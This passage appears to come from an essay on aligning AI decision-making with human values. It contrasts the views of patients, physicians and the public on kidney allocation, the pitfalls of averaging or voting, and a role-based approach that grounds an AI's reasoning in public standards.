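Values are also the hardest of the three to establish. An engineer can read the features off a form and test a rule with well-chosen pairs of cases. To learn why drinking counts, the engineer usually has to ask people, and their answers have the weaknesses of self-reports.

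### Patients, physicians and the public

The physician's process is only one that an AI could follow, and her patients never agreed to it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reviews research on what different groups think should decide who gets a kidney. In a study by Tong and others, nephrologists, who specialise in kidney disease, tended to put patients' health first and preferred to leave social questions to policymakers. Patients in Britain and Australia considered both medical facts, such as how well donor and recipient match, and personal ones, such as age. They disagreed about how to balance the benefit of a transplant against equal access to one. Krütli and others found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies.

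An AI modelled on one of those nephrologists might ignore whether a patient has dependents, which many laypeople would consider. The nephrologist may also think, on reflection, that such questions aren't hers to answer. The hospital would then have to ask someone else in order to follow the process she endorses.

Voting can combine people's choices, but averaging their decision processes can produce a process that nobody uses. Suppose half of a committee gives a patient 2 points for having any dependents, and the other half gives 1 point per dependent. The average is 1.5 points for one dependent, 2 for two and 3 for four. An AI built on this average would score patients in a way that no member does. The committee could vote on each pair of patients instead, but then the AI would have no shared reasoning to explain.

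The result of a vote can also be less stable than it looks. On one of the hard pairs in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, patient A received 52.9% of choices, but participants went against their own usual answer about 14% of the time, so the same people might favour patient B a month later. The researchers also note that combining everyone's judgments can drown out minority views.

### Answering to a role

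Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should start from the normative standards that suit its social role, not from any individual's preferences. They think everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant, for example, would act as a good assistant should, and not simply do whatever its user wants at the moment. They accept preference matching for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

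Their reasons include the problems described above, that a person's preferences change and may not settle every case. They add that the preferences may be unacceptable. Requiring the person to endorse the process doesn't solve this last problem. Suppose the hiring manager reflects calmly and at length, with all the facts in front of her, and still wants to hire only men. An AI that followed the process she endorses would hire only men, unlike one that followed the standards of fair recruitment.

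Under the role view, how an AI reasons still matters, because many roles come with standards for reasons as well as for decisions. A judge who reaches the correct sentence because she dislikes the defendant has done her job badly. A sentencing AI would likewise have to reason in the right way, but the standard would be public rather than the reasoning of a particular judge.

Institutions face a problem similar to the hiring manager's when they try to state such a standard. Weller and Barkett ask whether an organisation's AI should follow its historical practice, its stated ethical commitments or current regulation. Historical practice corresponds to the manager's actual process, and stated commitments correspond to the process she reports. Regulation has no counterpart in her case, because it comes from outside the organisation and is binding even if the organisation disagrees with it.

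The main difficulty for the role view is that people who disagree about dependents may also disagree about the standard. A negotiated rule is easier to accept than a colleague's private ranking, since each side can tolerate a compromise it wouldn't have chosen. But someone still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. The view is also less useful when the work is personal. A literary editor who wants help with first readings wants the AI to follow her own taste, so a standard that suited all editors would not help her much.

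The two approaches can be combined, with the standards of a role determining which considerations are allowed or required and a person's endorsed process determining the rest. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network designs the policies for allocating kidneys, so a physician there can't apply her own ranking. If two patients tied under those policies, her hospital could let an AI choose between them as she would when calm and rested. The patient who lost could fairly ask why the physician's values should determine the choice, and the hospital might find a lottery easier to defend.
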